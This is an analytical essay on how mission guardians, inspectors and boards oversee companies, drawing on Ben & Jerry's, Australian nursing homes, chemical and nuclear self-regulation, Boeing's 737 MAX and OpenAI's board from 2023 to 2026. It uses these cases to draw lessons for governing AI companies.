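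The conflict continued through 2026. In June, Cohen complained that Magnum was stopping the brand from criticising President Trump, while Magnum called the brand a "bold voice for social justice" (The Straits Times, *Ben & Jerry’s co-founder says brand being ‘destroyed’ by Magnum*, 2026). In July, the company's charitable foundation warned that a loss of funding threatened its operations, and Magnum replied that it was "firmly committed" to funding it (Harvey, *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*, 2026). On 21 August, a federal judge dismissed major parts of the board's lawsuit (Stempel, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry’s lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*, 2026), but claims about payments and governance survived (Inklebarger, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*, 2026). In September, Magnum accused Mittal, its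 opponent in a bitter dispute, of abusive conduct as chair (Claims Journal, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, 2026).

Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, that the fight was about whether the company would keep taking "stands that not everybody agrees with". Unilever argued that the board had departed from its role. Fried and Reiter point out that the founding documents call the social mission progressive but "nonpartisan" and list priorities such as sustainability, philanthropy and opposition to genetically modified ingredients. Both sides had agreed to a mission in 2000, but twenty years later they disagreed about what it covered, and no neutral body was responsible for deciding.

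### Guardians who answer to no one

Fried and Reiter call mission guardians like these "agents without principals". Investors cannot dismiss them, and no one can tie their pay to how well they achieve a goal as open-ended as benefiting society. Critics usually worry that guardians will give in to commercial pressure and do too little, as the theory of amoral drift suggests. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also do too much, harming both investors and the mission.

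Fried and Reiter think this happened at Ben & Jerry's. Unilever faced lawsuits, boycotts and divestment, while the Israeli manufacturer gained a permanent right to make the sales that the board had tried to end. They see a similar pattern in the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in 2023. This can happen even when guardians are not selfish. The directors at Ben & Jerry's may have fully believed in their cause and, as Fried and Reiter suggest, either misjudged their power or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding.

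Some of the damage is less certain than their argument implies. Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value around the time of the announcement, but it also published disappointing results then, so nobody can say how much the board cost it. The harm to the mission depends on what would have happened otherwise. Without an independent board, Unilever would presumably have gone on selling ice cream in the territories anyway. The board's campaign made those sales harder to stop, but it did not create them. The first settlement also included $5 million for humanitarian and human rights groups and, after an amendment, $2 million a year for Palestinian almond farmers, although the board says that Unilever broke its promises. (Fried and Reiter also disclose that Fried was an expert witness in a private arbitration related to one of the disputes they describe.)

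The failure may have come more from divided power than from a lack of accountability. The board could announce a policy, but Unilever controlled the people and assets needed to carry it out. Novo Nordisk's foundation did not have this problem because it could replace directors who disagreed with it. Thomsen also reports that foundations whose board members choose their own successors perform no worse financially than those whose members are appointed by outsiders, and perhaps better.

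Fried and Reiter answer the Danish evidence well by pointing out that Novo Nordisk's foundation needs dividends to pay for its research and charity, so its mission and its investors' interests mostly coincide. Guardians at an AI company might have to stop a product that would earn billions, and Danish profitability figures cannot show how well they would make that decision. Fried and Reiter also doubt that guardians at one or two AI companies would do the public much good, since rivals could pursue whatever those companies gave up. This is a serious objection to relying on guardians alone, though a company can still reduce the risks from its own models.

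The best reply to Fried and Reiter is that guardians should answer to someone other than investors. A guardian's purpose is to put the mission first even when that costs investors money, and that is when investors who can dismiss a guardian are most likely to do so. A court or public agency could instead hold guardians to a written purpose, make them give reasons and remove those who abuse their position. Denmark's agency already does part of this, but it checks only whether foundations obey the law and their charters, so it might well have allowed a legal but self-defeating boycott. An agency that had to decide whether an AI company's guardians were right to release or stop a model would need to understand the model itself.

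## Inspection and self-regulation in nursing homes, chemicals, nuclear power and aviation

A public agency that inspects companies has to decide how far to trust them. Unlike most players in the laboratory experiments, its inspectors deal with the same people repeatedly. Some of the best evidence on trust in such a relationship comes from Australian nursing homes. In chemicals, nuclear power and aviation, American companies did much of the checking themselves, with very different results.

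### Australian nursing homes

In 1987 the Australian government took over the inspection of nursing homes from the states and introduced 31 standards on matters such as health care, privacy and safety. *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1996) reports on a study that followed 410 homes around the four largest cities. At least two inspectors, one of them a trained nurse, visited each home for an average of six and a half hours. They rated the home on every standard, then discussed the ratings with staff and agreed what the home would put right. Inspectors returned to 341 of the homes, mostly 18 to 20 months later. The ratings were unusually reliable, with scores correlating at 0.93 or more when independent inspectors rated the same 50 homes.

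In *Trust and Compliance* (1994), Braithwaite and Makkai studied whether trust builds goodwill in these homes. Homes complied better after inspections in which managers believed the inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. But inspectors also intervened more in homes that seemed likely to slip into poor care, so some of the less trusted homes may have had worse results anyway.

Inspectors could trust people without overlooking what they did wrong. Makkai and Braithwaite's *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* (1994) divides the inspection teams by their attitude to homes that broke the rules. Some believed in reintegrative shaming, which Harris (2006), in *Reintegrative Shaming, Shame, and Criminal Justice*, defines as disapproval that respects the person and ends in forgiveness. Others had a stigmatising attitude, closer to treating the offender as a bad person.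 A third group preferred tolerance and understanding. Compliance improved after visits from the reintegrative teams and fell by about the same amount after visits from the stigmatising ones. The results for homes visited by tolerant teams were between these two.

Nursing homes did better when inspectors objected to poor care than when they excused it, which counts against reading stewardship theory as advice to leave good people alone. Reintegrative shaming also had no effect where the home and its inspectors did not depend on each other. An AI regulator whose staff know a company only through its published reports may therefore gain little from wording its criticism carefully.

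Harris thinks the nursing-home result is probably the strongest support for the theory, but reports that later tests were mixed. In a telephone survey of adults, people who had experienced more stigma thought they were more likely to offend, but those who had experienced more reintegrative shaming did not think they were less likely to. Two studies of schoolchildren also linked stigmatisation by parents to more bullying. The evidence against treating people with contempt is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence for any particular kind of disapproval.

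Makkai and Braithwaite's 1996 study also compared three possible influences on whether homes improved, after allowing for their first ratings.

| Possible influence | Change in standards met, out of 31, for each point on its scale | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspectors' use of praise | +0.62 | 0.19 |
| Manager's view of how fair the process was | +0.15 | 0.20 |
| Manager's expectation of detection and punishment | +0.01 | 0.02 |

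Only the effect of praise is distinguishable from zero, though the sizes of the effects are not directly comparable because the scales differ. A difference of one standard deviation in inspectors' praise scores (2.43) would correspond to about one and a half more standards met. Inspectors described their general habits rather than how they had treated a particular home, so it is less likely that the association arose because good homes earned more praise.

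Managers' overall sense of fairness correlated at 0.54 with their satisfaction with the inspection programme, but it did not predict improvement. A company's praise for its regulator is therefore weak evidence that the oversight is working. One part of fairness did predict improvement, namely managers' feeling that they had some influence over the process, for example because inspectors took notice of what they told them. Makkai and Braithwaite considered whether these managers had merely talked inspectors into better ratings, but thought this hard to reconcile with how closely independent inspectors agreed.

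*Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (Braithwaite and Makkai) found some evidence that nursing homes complied better if their chief executives thought inspectors were likely to detect violations, but no evidence that the likelihood or severity of punishment mattered. *Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence* (Makkai and Braithwaite 1994), which followed homes over time, again found partial support for an effect of detection. However, homes in the same state faced much the same sanctions, so these studies mostly compare managers' beliefs about those sanctions. They cannot show how homes would behave if inspectors had no sanctions.

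### A ladder of sanctions

Drawing on fieldwork in nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) proposed a way to combine trust with punishment in *Responsive Regulation*. Under responsive regulation, an agency begins with persuasion and moves to harsher sanctions only if persuasion fails. Ayres and Braithwaite picture the sanctions as a pyramid because the agency should use the mildest ones most often. A typical pyramid runs from persuasion through warning letters, civil penalties and criminal penalties to suspending and then revoking a licence. Healy and Braithwaite (2006), in *Designing safer health care through responsive regulation*, stress that regulators must also be willing to return to milder measures once a company complies.

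Australian officials could take several such steps. They could withhold a nursing home's annual funding increase, stop paying for new residents or cut off its funding completely. State governments could prosecute the owner or withdraw the home's licence.

Ayres and Braithwaite give practical reasons for starting with persuasion. Punishment is expensive, and mine inspectors who prosecute everything will spend more time in court than in mines. If companies respond by looking for loopholes, officials write more rules to close them, and inspectors end up checking small, visible violations while missing larger problems. Punishment also insults people who were trying to do the right thing. It may also hurt the wrong people. The head of an American nursing-home association told Makkai and Braithwaite that owners who resented a fine would take the money out of residents' food or medical supplies.

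But persuasion alone invites abuse. Ayres and Braithwaite cite Chester Bowles, who helped run American price controls during the Second World War. He estimated that 20% of firms would obey any rule unconditionally and 5% would try to evade it. The other 75% would probably obey, but only if the threat to punish the dishonest 5% was credible. If he was right, punishing cheats also protects the goodwill of firms that would otherwise feel foolish for complying.

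Unlike the break-even rule for control, the ladder doesn't require an estimate of how many managers are stewards. Inspectors can learn from how each manager responds, and they don't have to classify anyone permanently as a steward or an agent. Ayres and Braithwaite describe a nursing-home administrator who wept when inspectors criticised her, and who plainly cared about her residents but also enjoyed having power over them. They argue that most executives have both a law-abiding and a profit-seeking self, and that a good inspector tries to bring out the law-abiding one.

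The political scientist John Scholz had reached a similar conclusion by assuming that companies care only about money. He recommended tit-for-tat, in which the regulator cooperates until the company cheats, then punishes it, and forgives it when it complies again. In a simplified version, let g be what a company gains by skipping a safety requirement, d the chance that the regulator finds out and c what the regulator's tougher treatment would then cost the company. A purely selfish company will comply only if

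g < d × c

If skipping a test saves a company $10 million and the regulator has a 50% chance of finding out, the crackdown has to cost the company more than $20 million to deter it. If the chance is 2%, the crackdown has to cost more than $500 million, which few regulators would be able or willing to impose. Better detection therefore makes moderate sanctions much more useful, which may be why nursing-home managers responded more to the chance of being caught than to the penalty.

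Tit-for-tat also has a drawback that Scholz acknowledged. A regulator who trusts first loses the first round to every company that cheats. That is tolerable if a nursing home neglects its activities programme for a few months, but perhaps not if an AI company releases a dangerous model that others can copy and nobody can recall. A regulator could demand proof of safety before any irreversible step and use the ladder for everything else. The top of the ladder must also include ways to stop a company altogether. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that fines will not work on irrational owners, and they may also fail with a sincere executive who believes the regulator is mistaken.

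Mascini (2013) notes in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?* that gradual escalation has proved difficult to carry out. *Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007) describes American inspectors who thought a nursing home should probably close but did little about it, because a lawyer had recently given them such a rough time over another home.

That home also practised what Braithwaite and colleagues call ritualism, going through the required motions while losing sight of their purpose. Inspectors had told it to include goals in residents' care plans, so staff wrote easy ones, such as one resident keeping food out of her purse three days a week. An AI company could similarly satisfy a requirement to test its models by choosing tests it knows they will pass.

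Australia's later record shows that a good inspection system can decay. Sheehy (2019), in *Bupa's nursing home scandal is more evidence of a deep crisis*, reports that 45 of the 72 Australian homes run by Bupa, the country's largest operator, failed health and safety standards. *Why regulators need to get back on the beat*, an article from the school of government ANZSOG, describes a long-term shift from visits to desk audits, in which companies submit data and an official decides whether to investigate. Desk audits save money, but officials lose much of the personal contact that seems to have made the earlier inspections effective.

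### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The American industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme of principles and management codes on matters such as pollution, accidents and dealings with neighbours. From 1989 every member had to commit to it. But members mostly graded their own progress, and the association did not expel those that fell short.

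Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used government data on toxic emissions from about 3,600 plants between 1987 and 1996, weighted the chemicals by toxicity, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same industry. Members tended to be dirtier than non-members to begin with. After the programme started, they reduced their relative pollution more slowly than non-members.

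The comparison with non-members matters because the association could truthfully advertise large reductions in members' emissions, even though emissions were also falling elsewhere. King and Lenox concluded that companies had probably used membership as cover, and that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. Companies that expected trouble with pollution may also have had more reason to join, so the programme may not explain all of the members' slower progress. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later tried to account for this and still found that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the programme.

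By contrast, the same two economists found that participation appeared to reduce the likelihood of an accident at a plant by more than two-thirds. An explosion can destroy a company's equipment, kill its workers and bring the whole industry bad publicity, whereas routine pollution mostly harms neighbours, who may never learn its source. If both results are right, the companies kept the promises that also served their own interests. Voluntary commitments by AI companies may likewise do more to prevent theft of their valuable models than to prevent harm that outsiders bear and cannot easily trace.

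Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) examined when companies keep such promises. The US Environmental Protection Agency offers reduced penalties to companies that find, report and correct their own violations. Short and Toffel studied industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to policing themselves in this way. Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to do so if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through.

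These results fit the nursing-home studies well. Close observation seems to support good intentions, while an open threat may replace them with a wish to be left alone by the regulator. Short and Toffel concluded that self-policing can add to ordinary enforcement but cannot replace it. Their finding about bad records is also discouraging for any government that hopes to reform a careless AI company by having it write its own safety policy.

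### Peer inspection in American nuclear power

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 convinced the companies running America's nuclear plants that one more accident anywhere could ruin them all. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations by the end of that year. The main study of the institute is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

About every two years, the institute sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. The team includes experienced staff on loan from other nuclear companies, who watch operators at work, question managers and look for practices that fall short of the best in the industry. They know the job well enough to notice what a government inspector checking compliance with rules could miss, and they take ideas home to their own plants. The institute then gives the plant a confidential grade and discusses the problems with the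 company's chief executive.

In Rees's account, technical advice alone had limited influence in the early years because plant managers could ignore it. The institute became much more effective when it turned to chief executives. At a yearly meeting, it showed them how every plant had performed, so the head of a badly run company had to face other chief executives whose businesses that company was endangering. This pressure works on both stewards and self-interested executives, because neither group likes to look incompetent in front of peers.

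Insurance adds a financial reason to cooperate. The nuclear companies jointly own an insurer that covers damage to their plants. The national commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied the institute as a possible model for offshore drilling. It reported that the insurer required companies to belong to the institute and considered their grades when setting premiums.

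The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, backs up both. It keeps its own inspectors at every plant and can shut one down. The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania showed why the institute needed this backing. The institute had criticised the plant's management for years, with little effect. In 1987 the commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute's president then sent the company a scathing letter about its leadership, and the company's chief executive and president soon left. Peer pressure had failed until the regulator closed the plant, but the institute could then demand changes that the regulator might have found hard to impose.

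Safety improved over this period. In 1980 a typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the late 1990s it had fewer than one. But the regulator had also become stricter, and companies had bought better equipment. Since every operator joined the institute, researchers have no non-members to compare them with, so nobody can say how much of the improvement the institute caused.

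The system has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Neither the institute nor the federal regulator had caught the damage, and the company later admitted that employees had given the regulator false information about the lid's condition. Even expert peer inspectors depend on plant staff to tell them where to look.

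The institute keeps its reports confidential so that companies will speak frankly. A federal appeals court supported this in 1992, when it allowed the regulator to withhold reports that the institute had given it voluntarily. As in Adams and Ferreira's model of friendly boards, people reveal more to someone who will do less with the information. But confidentiality also means that the public has to trust the regulator, which can see the institute's findings, to act when the institute cannot get a company to change.

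### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

American aviation regulators have long relied on employees of aircraft companies to help certify that designs are safe. The Federal Aviation Administration does not have enough engineers to check every component, and the manufacturer's engineers often know the aircraft better. For decades the agency appointed many of these employees and dealt with them directly. Under a system that Boeing joined in 2009, Boeing chose them and they reported to its managers. They were supposed to act on the agency's behalf while Boeing paid them and decided their promotions.

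Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor on each plane triggered the software. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

In September 2020 the Democratic majority on the House transportation committee published the most detailed inquiry into how this happened. Boeing was racing to catch up with a new Airbus model and had a countdown clock in a conference room for the programme. The company had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX, so it had a strong reason to present the software as a minor change. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who acted for the regulator, 39% of respondents said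 they perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it.

The committee also found that important facts never reached the agency. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and judged the outcome catastrophic. The company's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four. Some of the employees acting for the regulator knew about the test, but Boeing did not tell the agency. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the officials who decided how much training airline pilots would need. (A jury later acquitted one of the two, and prosecutors never charged the other.)

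At least some of Boeing's engineers cared about safety. In 2015 one of them asked colleagues in an email whether the software was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, which turned out to be the critical flaw, but the question stayed inside the company. Even if most of the people checking the aircraft were stewards, they worked for managers with a deadline, and a steward of Boeing could sincerely believe that certifying the MAX on time was good for everyone at the company.

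An expert committee appointed by the US transportation secretary was less critical in January 2020. It considered delegation effective on the whole and advised the government to improve it, not abandon it. But a regulator that delegates most of the checking can lose the knowledge it needs to notice when the checking goes wrong. An international panel of aviation regulators found in October 2019 that the agency had known too little about the software to judge it as a complete system. The panel also questioned whether the agency's office for overseeing Boeing, with about 45 staff, had enough people and expertise. Boeing had roughly 1,500 employees acting for the regulator.

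Afterwards the agency tightened and then partly relaxed its oversight, roughly as in Ayres and Braithwaite's ladder. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. It began to return part of that authority in September 2025. In 2020 Congress passed a law that required the agency to approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf and prohibited managers from interfering with them. An expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing's managers could still retaliate against such employees, for example through decisions about pay.

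Elsewhere in aviation, trust can work under different arrangements. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which passes on the lessons without names. Unlike Boeing's engineers, who had to report problems to the organisation that decided their pay, these pilots report to an agency that has no power over them. A pilot who reports promptly can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation.

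### Who pays for a rival's accident

In both the chemical industry's failures and Boeing's, the people who assessed safety worked for a company that stood to lose from an unfavourable finding, and outsiders learned too little to correct them. The nuclear institute's inspectors come from other companies, and a chief executive who ignores them may face higher insurance premiums and a regulator with its own staff at the plant. The Australian inspectors worked for the government and could observe the residents directly. Both groups of inspectors treated managers with some respect but did not have to rely entirely on what managers told them.

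Nuclear companies also have an unusually direct interest in each other's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own liability insurance covers, the owners of all American reactors must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors could owe $1.6 billion for an accident at someone else's plant. Reducing the chance of such an accident by one in a thousand is worth up to $1.6 million to that company, before counting the risk that public anger would close its own plants.

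Airlines share some of this interest, since a crash can make people afraid to fly with any airline. From the late 1990s, American airlines, manufacturers, unions and regulators pooled safety data and agreed on improvements. The Federal Aviation Administration reported that the risk of dying on a commercial flight fell by 83% in ten years. Manufacturers are in a different position because a competitor may benefit from a crash. The MAX crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion and hurt its suppliers and the airlines that had bought the aircraft, but Airbus was well placed to win orders.

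AI companies may be more like Airbus, which can gain customers when a rival has an accident, than like nuclear plant owners, who can all suffer from an accident at one plant. If a disaster at one AI company would bring a competitor $1.6 billion in profit from customers who switch, the competitor would lose an expected $1.6 million by reducing the probability of that disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The competitor would instead gain from preventing the disaster if the public would blame AI in general and governments would restrict every company, as the nuclear industry feared after Three Mile Island. But executives may not expect that, or may believe that their own reputation for safety would protect them.

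Peer inspection would also be harder to arrange among AI companies. When American nuclear companies founded their institute, most were regional monopolies that lost nothing by showing a distant company how they ran a reactor. An AI company that admitted a competitor's engineers could reveal methods worth billions. This obstacle might be less serious than it looks, because the nuclear institute survived the introduction of competition into many electricity markets in the 1990s. The economist Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety did not deteriorate at the plants that moved into those markets. However, the plants' operators sold identical electricity from reactors with decades-old designs, so they had few secrets like those AI companies guard.

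Governments could create some of the missing shared interest by requiring AI companies to pay into a common fund for damage that any one of them causes, with lower payments for companies that pass inspection. A careful company would then have a financial reason to report a careless one. However, the fund's managers would need a reliable way to grade the companies, and they would have less experience to draw on than the nuclear inspectors, who knew from long practice what a well-run reactor looks like.

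## OpenAI's board, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI has tried two arrangements for protecting its mission. In the first, a non-profit board had full legal power over the business. The board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days. The second arrangement dates from October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure on condition that a committee of the non-profit could stop the company from releasing a model.

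### A charity in charge of a business

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit funded by donations. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes how OpenAI's founders later concluded that they could not compete without much more capital. From 2019 they created for-profit subsidiaries, which sold shares to investors and gave shares to employees, while the non-profit's board kept control of the whole organisation.

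The design treated investors as agents. It capped their profits at up to 100 times what they had put in, and anything above the cap would go to the non-profit. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. The cap would matter if OpenAI came to dominate the economy, since investors would gain nothing from profits above it. But it did little to make them patient before then, because an investor who hopes to turn $10 million into $200 million gains as much from an early launch with the cap as without it.

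The same design relied on the directors to act as stewards. A non-profit has no shareholders, so nobody outside the board could vote them out. In general, only a fellow director or a state attorney general could sue them for neglecting the charity's purpose. OpenAI stressed that its independent directors held no shares. Altman presented the board's power over him as a safeguard, telling Bloomberg in June 2023 that "the board can fire me".

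The founders created no comparable check on employees or on Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars and supplied the computing power. Either could halt OpenAI's work by leaving.

### The removal of Sam Altman

Several directors left in 2023, which reduced the board to six. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. If Altman and Brockman opposed a decision, the outsiders needed Sutskever's vote for a majority.

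On 17 November the other four directors dismissed Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them and that this had hindered their work, but they gave no examples.

Much of the outside directors' evidence came from inside the company. Sutskever later testified that he had written them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, and that most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Outside directors often know too little to challenge a chief executive, and these three could act only after senior staff told them what to look for. They also relied heavily on those few people being right.

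In a 2024 podcast, Toner said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. OpenAI's new chair, Bret Taylor, replied that he was disappointed she was still revisiting these issues.

More testimony followed in May 2026, when a jury heard a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a competitor. Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman had abandoned the charity's mission in order to enrich insiders. California Insider reports that Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without first informing the board. Zilis has children with Musk, which is a reason for caution, but Toner had said the same two years earlier. Executives may not have thought the launch needed the board's attention,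 because ChatGPT was based on technology that developers could already use and OpenAI did not foresee its success.

Piedmont Exedra reports that a director who had voted to remove Altman, a former safety employee and an expert on non-profits each suggested that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission. Altman acknowledged "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" but testified that he was "not trying to deceive the board", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The jury sided with Altman and OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Musk's claims concerned the charity's purpose and money, so the verdict did not settle whether Altman had been candid in 2023.

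Zilis also described a proposal to buy energy from Helion, a nuclear-fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had a financial interest. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, she said that both men disclosed their interests and did not vote on the deal, but that it still struck her as a "major bet on a speculative technology". The usual conflict-of-interest rules had worked, but the other directors still had to judge for themselves whether the deal was wise.

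OpenAI's new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's removal. Stokel-Walker reports that the firm found a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had prompted the decision. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board had acted within its discretion, but Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The old directors had also acted without fully investigating, warning important stakeholders or letting Altman respond. OpenAI never published the full report, so outsiders can't check how well the evidence supports these conclusions.

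Directors who no longer believe their chief executive have lost their main source of information on whether a model is safe, so the finding is less reassuring about safety than it sounds.

### The staff letter and Altman's return

Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Murati and Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Four days after Altman's removal, OpenAI announced that he would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and only D'Angelo stayed.

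Investors had no votes on the non-profit's board, but Microsoft had other ways to apply pressure. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* quotes Altman's earlier remark that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off from its servers. Microsoft was also central to the talks over Altman's return. Its job offers made the OpenAI employees' threat to leave believable, since they would not risk unemployment.

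Observers disagree about why so many people signed. Some think they were protecting their shares. OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell shares to investors, and after the board removed Altman, some of those investors pulled out or considered valuing the company at zero. The sale closed in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. An employee whose shares might have been worth $1 million had an obvious reason to want Altman back.

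The other reading is that the signatories were loyal to the organisation. They wrote that the board lacked competence and care for the mission. The board had removed their leader without explanation and brought the company close to collapse, which a devoted employee would also want to stop. Sutskever is the best evidence for this reading, because he risked the value of his own shares by voting for the removal, then publicly regretted it and promised to do everything he could to reunite the company. OpenAI had also roughly doubled its staff that year, so many signatories were recent recruits who had earned little of their stock so far, though they too stood to lose what they had been promised.

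The letter does little to show whether employees signed for money or out of concern for the organisation, and most probably had both motives. Suppose that 95% of employees who cared only about money would have signed, and 90% of those who cared only about the organisation. A signature would then raise the odds that someone cared only about money by a factor of just 95/90, or about 1.06. Later signatures are even weaker evidence, because people who saw that most of their colleagues had signed had another reason to sign. It would help to know whether employees with very few shares signed as quickly as those with many, but nobody has published those figures.

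The two motives call for different remedies. If employees' shares were decisive, OpenAI could change how it pays them. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers giving employees more shares when the company meets safety goals, but notes that safety is hard to measure and that such awards usually cover three years, while some dangers may take much longer to appear. If loyalty was decisive, the directors needed the staff to know and trust them before the crisis, and they needed to give their reasons during it.

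Even directors who cared only about the public had reason to give in. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have continued much the same research at a company where the non-profit had no authority. The directors might have avoided that choice by preparing better, for example by agreeing on a successor whom staff respected and explaining the decision to Microsoft beforehand. Novo Nordisk's foundation replaced most of a board in 2025 without a similar revolt, though it left the new chief executive in place.

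### The agreements that restricted criticism

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and to keep the promise itself secret. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign and believed he was giving up about 85% of his family's wealth.

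Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, that he had not known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that allowed OpenAI to take back earned shares. He may have signed them without reading them closely. OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their earned shares, and it released most of these employees from the promise.

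These agreements rested on the agency assumption that only a financial threat would keep departing employees from harming the company. For an overseer, the main harm was lost candour. When 50 people leave a company that lets them speak freely and none of them criticises its safety work, that is mildly reassuring, but their silence is very weak evidence if each would forfeit a fortune by speaking. The agreements also made it harder for directors to learn from others what a secretive chief executive had not told them.

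In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly asked AI companies to stop using such agreements and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts. Most of the signatories had worked at OpenAI, and several stayed anonymous.

### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI next proposed a restructuring that would have ended the non-profit's oversight of the business. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) reports that the company changed this plan after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta. In October 2025 OpenAI removed the cap on investors' profits and turned the business into a public benefit corporation controlled by the non-profit, which is now called the OpenAI Foundation.

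The foundation received 26% of the company's shares, then worth about $130 billion. Its control comes instead from a special class of stock that gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. When OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, the foundation's stake may have fallen to about 22%, but its power over the board stayed the same.

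The conditions are in a memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), and Delaware obtained similar ones. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics who consider the restructuring a major loss for the public, has compared the conditions with what OpenAI has disclosed. The table covers the terms that matter most for safety.

| Condition | What it assumes about people | Public record by September 2026 |
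| --- | --- | --- |
| On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission | They might otherwise favour investors | The rule is in the company's charter, but outsiders can't see how directors apply it |
| The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk limits | Executives may set those limits too generously | The committee has formally asked for two delays |
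| The committee's chair can attend all the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors | The company might leave an outsider uninformed | OpenAI has not described how this works in practice |
| Within a year, a second director must serve only on the foundation's board | People who serve on both boards have divided loyalties | Paul Christiano joined in September 2026 |
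| The company must provide the staff and resources the foundation reasonably needs | The company might starve its overseer | No sign of staff dedicated to oversight |

This design rests on much less trust in executives and directors than the original did, and it makes the guardians answer to someone other than investors. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. OpenAI's senior managers must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and a San Francisco court can settle disputes about the memorandum. But the memorandum lets the attorney general bill the foundation only for outside experts who review major corporate changes, such as a sale of the company, and not for experts who could judge whether a model is safe.

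### Who decides on a release

The chief executive normally decides whether to release a model. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group first assesses the model and recommends safeguards. Altman or someone he designates then makes the decision, as Stokel-Walker explains. The Safety and Security Committee can intervene.

Altman originally sat on that committee, which OpenAI created in May 2024. That September, OpenAI made it an independent body led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The Decoder lists the other members as D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman.

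The committee's strength depends on what happens when it does nothing. If it can only veto releases, the company can release a model unless members find a problem in time. If every release needs its approval, the company must wait until members are satisfied, which gives executives a reason to answer their questions. The memorandum promises "an effective approval right" through a contract between the foundation and the company, but OpenAI has not published that contract.

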